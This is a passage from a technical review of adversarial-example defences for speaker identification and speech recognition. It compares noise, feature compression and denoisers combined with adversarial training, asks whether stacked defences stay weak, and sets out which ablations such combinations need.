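For random transformations, the training attack averaged its gradients over 10 draws and the test attacks over 50. The training attack therefore needed 100 gradient computations per recording, compared with 10 for ordinary adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. FAKEBOB and Kenansville are black-box attacks.

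| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 rounds | FAKEBOB | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial | 95.67 | 53.83 | 85.63 | 0.03 |
| With added noise | 95.57 | 59.22 | 94.69 | 39.80 |
| With rounding | 95.74 | 64.08 | 79.84 | 0.31 |
| With mean of neighbouring samples | 93.59 | 43.12 | 83.55 | 0.03 |
| With median of neighbouring samples | 92.76 | 44.13 | 76.38 | 0.17 |
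| With down-sampling | 95.32 | 44.06 | 79.91 | 0.69 |
| With feature compression | 97.81 | 85.50 | 98.08 | 39.94 |

Adding noise to adversarial training improved accuracy under PGD by 5.4 points, or about 156 recordings, and lowered clean accuracy by about three recordings. By the earlier break-even formula, adding noise is worthwhile if attackers alter more than about 1.8% of recordings.

The biggest change was against Kenansville, the attack that deletes parts of a recording. Adversarial training on PGD examples gave no protection against it. Including Kenansville recordings in the training didn't help either and considerably lowered clean accuracy. Adding noise raised accuracy under the attack from almost zero to 39.8%.

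Some of that protection may come from disrupting the attack's search, as noise does to FAKEBOB. Kenansville sets how much to remove next based on whether its last attempt changed the identifier's output, and noise can change that output by chance. Feature compression, the other random transformation, gave almost the same accuracy, while none of the non-random ones exceeded 0.7%. An attacker could reduce the disruption by repeating each query several times.

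Rounding gave higher accuracy than noise under PGD, but this probably overstates its robustness, because PGD had to use an approximate gradient for the rounding step. FAKEBOB did more damage with rounding than without it. CW also succeeded on nearly every recording with a perturbation 46.6 dB below the speech, compared with 37.0 dB for adversarial training alone, so it needed only a third of the amplitude.

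Smoothing and down-sampling lowered accuracy on both clean and PGD-attacked recordings. They remove detail the network could use, and they add no variety because they always change a recording in the same way. Two frequency filters were much worse. With either one, the network identified fewer than 25% of its training recordings and about 2% of new ones.

### Feature compression under stronger attacks

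The best defence to combine with adversarial training was feature compression, which replaces groups of similar frames with their averages. It also raised clean accuracy by 2.1 points. Chen and colleagues attribute its success to the random choice of starting frames, which varies the result more than added noise does.

That randomness also makes the defence harder to test properly. Accuracy kept falling as the attack averaged over more draws, and stabilised only at about 275 draws, far more than the 50 used in the main comparison. Accuracy with added noise stabilised at about 50 draws.

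Chen and colleagues then tuned the attacks on 1,000 of the test recordings. With 275 draws, 100 rounds and a smaller step size, accuracy with feature compression fell to 60.6%. A tuned attack on adversarial training alone reduced accuracy to 47.0%, so feature compression's lead shrank from 31.7 points to 13.6. They tuned the step size only for these two systems, so the 59.2% for added noise isn't comparable with either tuned figure.

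The tuned attack on feature compression needed 27,500 gradient computations per recording, compared with 100 for an attack on adversarial training alone. Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage, although extra computation only slows an attacker down.

The loudness of successful attacks is stronger evidence that the combination helps. With a margin of 25, CW fooled the identifier on nearly every recording, but the average perturbation was only 15.6 dB below the speech, loud enough for most listeners to notice.

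### Do stacked weak defences stay weak?

Combining defences can look very powerful on paper. If three detectors each missed 20% of attacks, and their mistakes were independent, only 0.8% of attacks would get past all three. But an attacker who knows about the detectors can search for a perturbation that fools them all at once. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, used attacks of roughly this form on images:

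$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \sum_j J_j(x+\delta)$$

Each J measures how far the perturbation is from fooling one part of the defence. Each extra part gives the attacker one more condition to meet, but the attacker can change thousands of values in an image or recording to meet it.

He and colleagues tested three combined defences on up to 100 images from each dataset and defeated all of them on every image. One defence compared a classifier's answers for the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. On handwritten digits, fooling the classifier took an average L2 perturbation of 1.38 with no defence, 3.86 with colour reduction alone and 4.76 with the full combination. On small photographs, the full combination could be fooled with a smaller average perturbation than colour reduction alone (0.60 compared with 0.95).

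Fooling a second defence, which combined classifiers trained on different groups of digits, required a perturbation 81% larger than fooling a single classifier did. A third defence combined three unrelated detectors and raised the required size from 0.11 to only 0.18. Perturbations made to fool one detector also fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair, so the detectors' mistakes were clearly not independent.

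None of these defences put a denoiser or noise in front of an adversarially trained classifier. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues looked at defences closer to that setup and found that many combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. One was ME-Net, the image defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs them. Its adversarially trained version kept 50% accuracy in a test like the one its developers used, but only 32% when the attack averaged over 40 random deletions. Adversarial training alone kept more than 40% on the same kind of network.

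They think the attack used in ME-Net's training was probably too weak. If the training attack can't find the worst perturbations for the complete system, the network never learns to resist them. Another defence randomly mixed other images into the input of an adversarially trained network. In its developers' adaptive test, the defence had about 57% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for the network alone, but a better attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 43.9%.

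The speech results agree with He and colleagues for defences whose parts were built separately. With noise and a separately trained denoiser, Joshi and colleagues' recogniser still had a WER of 94%. Training the denoiser against attacks on the complete system produced a much stronger defence. He and colleagues' argument doesn't rule this out, because they didn't train their combined defences this way.

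ME-Net shows that such training isn't always enough. Chen and colleagues' training attack looks weak, because it averaged over 10 draws, whereas a reliable attack on feature compression needed about 275. Combining feature compression with adversarial training still beat adversarial training alone by 13.6 points. Either a weak training attack was good enough, or a better test attack would narrow the gap further.

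*ATHENA* (2020) takes the opposing view, that many weak defences can make up for one another's weaknesses if they differ enough. It found that different transformations of an image stop different attacks, and that no two or three were likely to stop them all. It therefore trains a separate classifier for each of many transformations and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. This is a good argument for variety when the defender doesn't know which standard attack to expect. It is a weaker one when the attacker targets the whole group, because He and colleagues' method needs only one extra term for each new classifier.

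### Which ablations a combination needs

An ablation is a test that removes one part of a system to see how much it contributes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends that developers of combined defences run ablations and explain why the parts should work well together. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) lists the lack of ablations among the flaws in the evaluation of a defence called Sabre.

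Adversarial training, a denoiser and noise can each be present or absent, which gives eight possible systems. Joshi and colleagues tested five of them. The table gives the WER of each under 500 rounds of PGD at ε = 0.01, with dashes for the untested ones. The two figures in the last row are for joint training and for training only the denoiser.

| Denoiser | Adversarial training | Without noise | With noise |
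|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 97.8 | 101.4 |
| Yes | No | – | 94.1 |
| No | Yes | – | 68.8 |
| Yes | Yes | – | 62.4 or 25.4 |

The most useful missing test is the trained combination without noise. If its WER were also about 25%, the noise would be unnecessary at this ε. Chen and colleagues compare adversarial training with and without each transformation, but they don't test the transformations on the same network with standard training, so their comparison can't show whether noise resists Kenansville only when combined with adversarial training.

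Removing part of a defence after training measures something different from training a new system without that part. Tramèr and colleagues removed the deletion and reconstruction steps from a version of ME-Net that had not been adversarially trained, then attacked the classifier alone. They couldn't reduce its accuracy below 10%, compared with 15% for the full defence. Most of the robustness therefore came from training on altered images rather than from processing images at the time of use.

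The same test on Joshi and colleagues' jointly trained system would show how much of the protection is in the recogniser. The answer is already known for the frozen version, because removing the denoiser and noise leaves the original undefended recogniser.

Every version needs to be tested with its own well-tuned attack, as the shrinking lead of feature compression shows. For systems with random noise, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests first fixing the noise to a single draw. If the attack fails even then, it is probably faulty. If it succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and see how much protection it adds.

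The comparison with adversarial training alone is useful only if that training was done well. The critique of Sabre found that Sabre's evaluation reported 30% accuracy for standard adversarial training in a setting where it should exceed 90%, which would make almost any new defence look good. Chen and colleagues' training attack used ten times as many gradient computations with noise as without it, so a fair comparison would also give ordinary adversarial training the same number, perhaps by using longer attacks or several random starting points for each recording.
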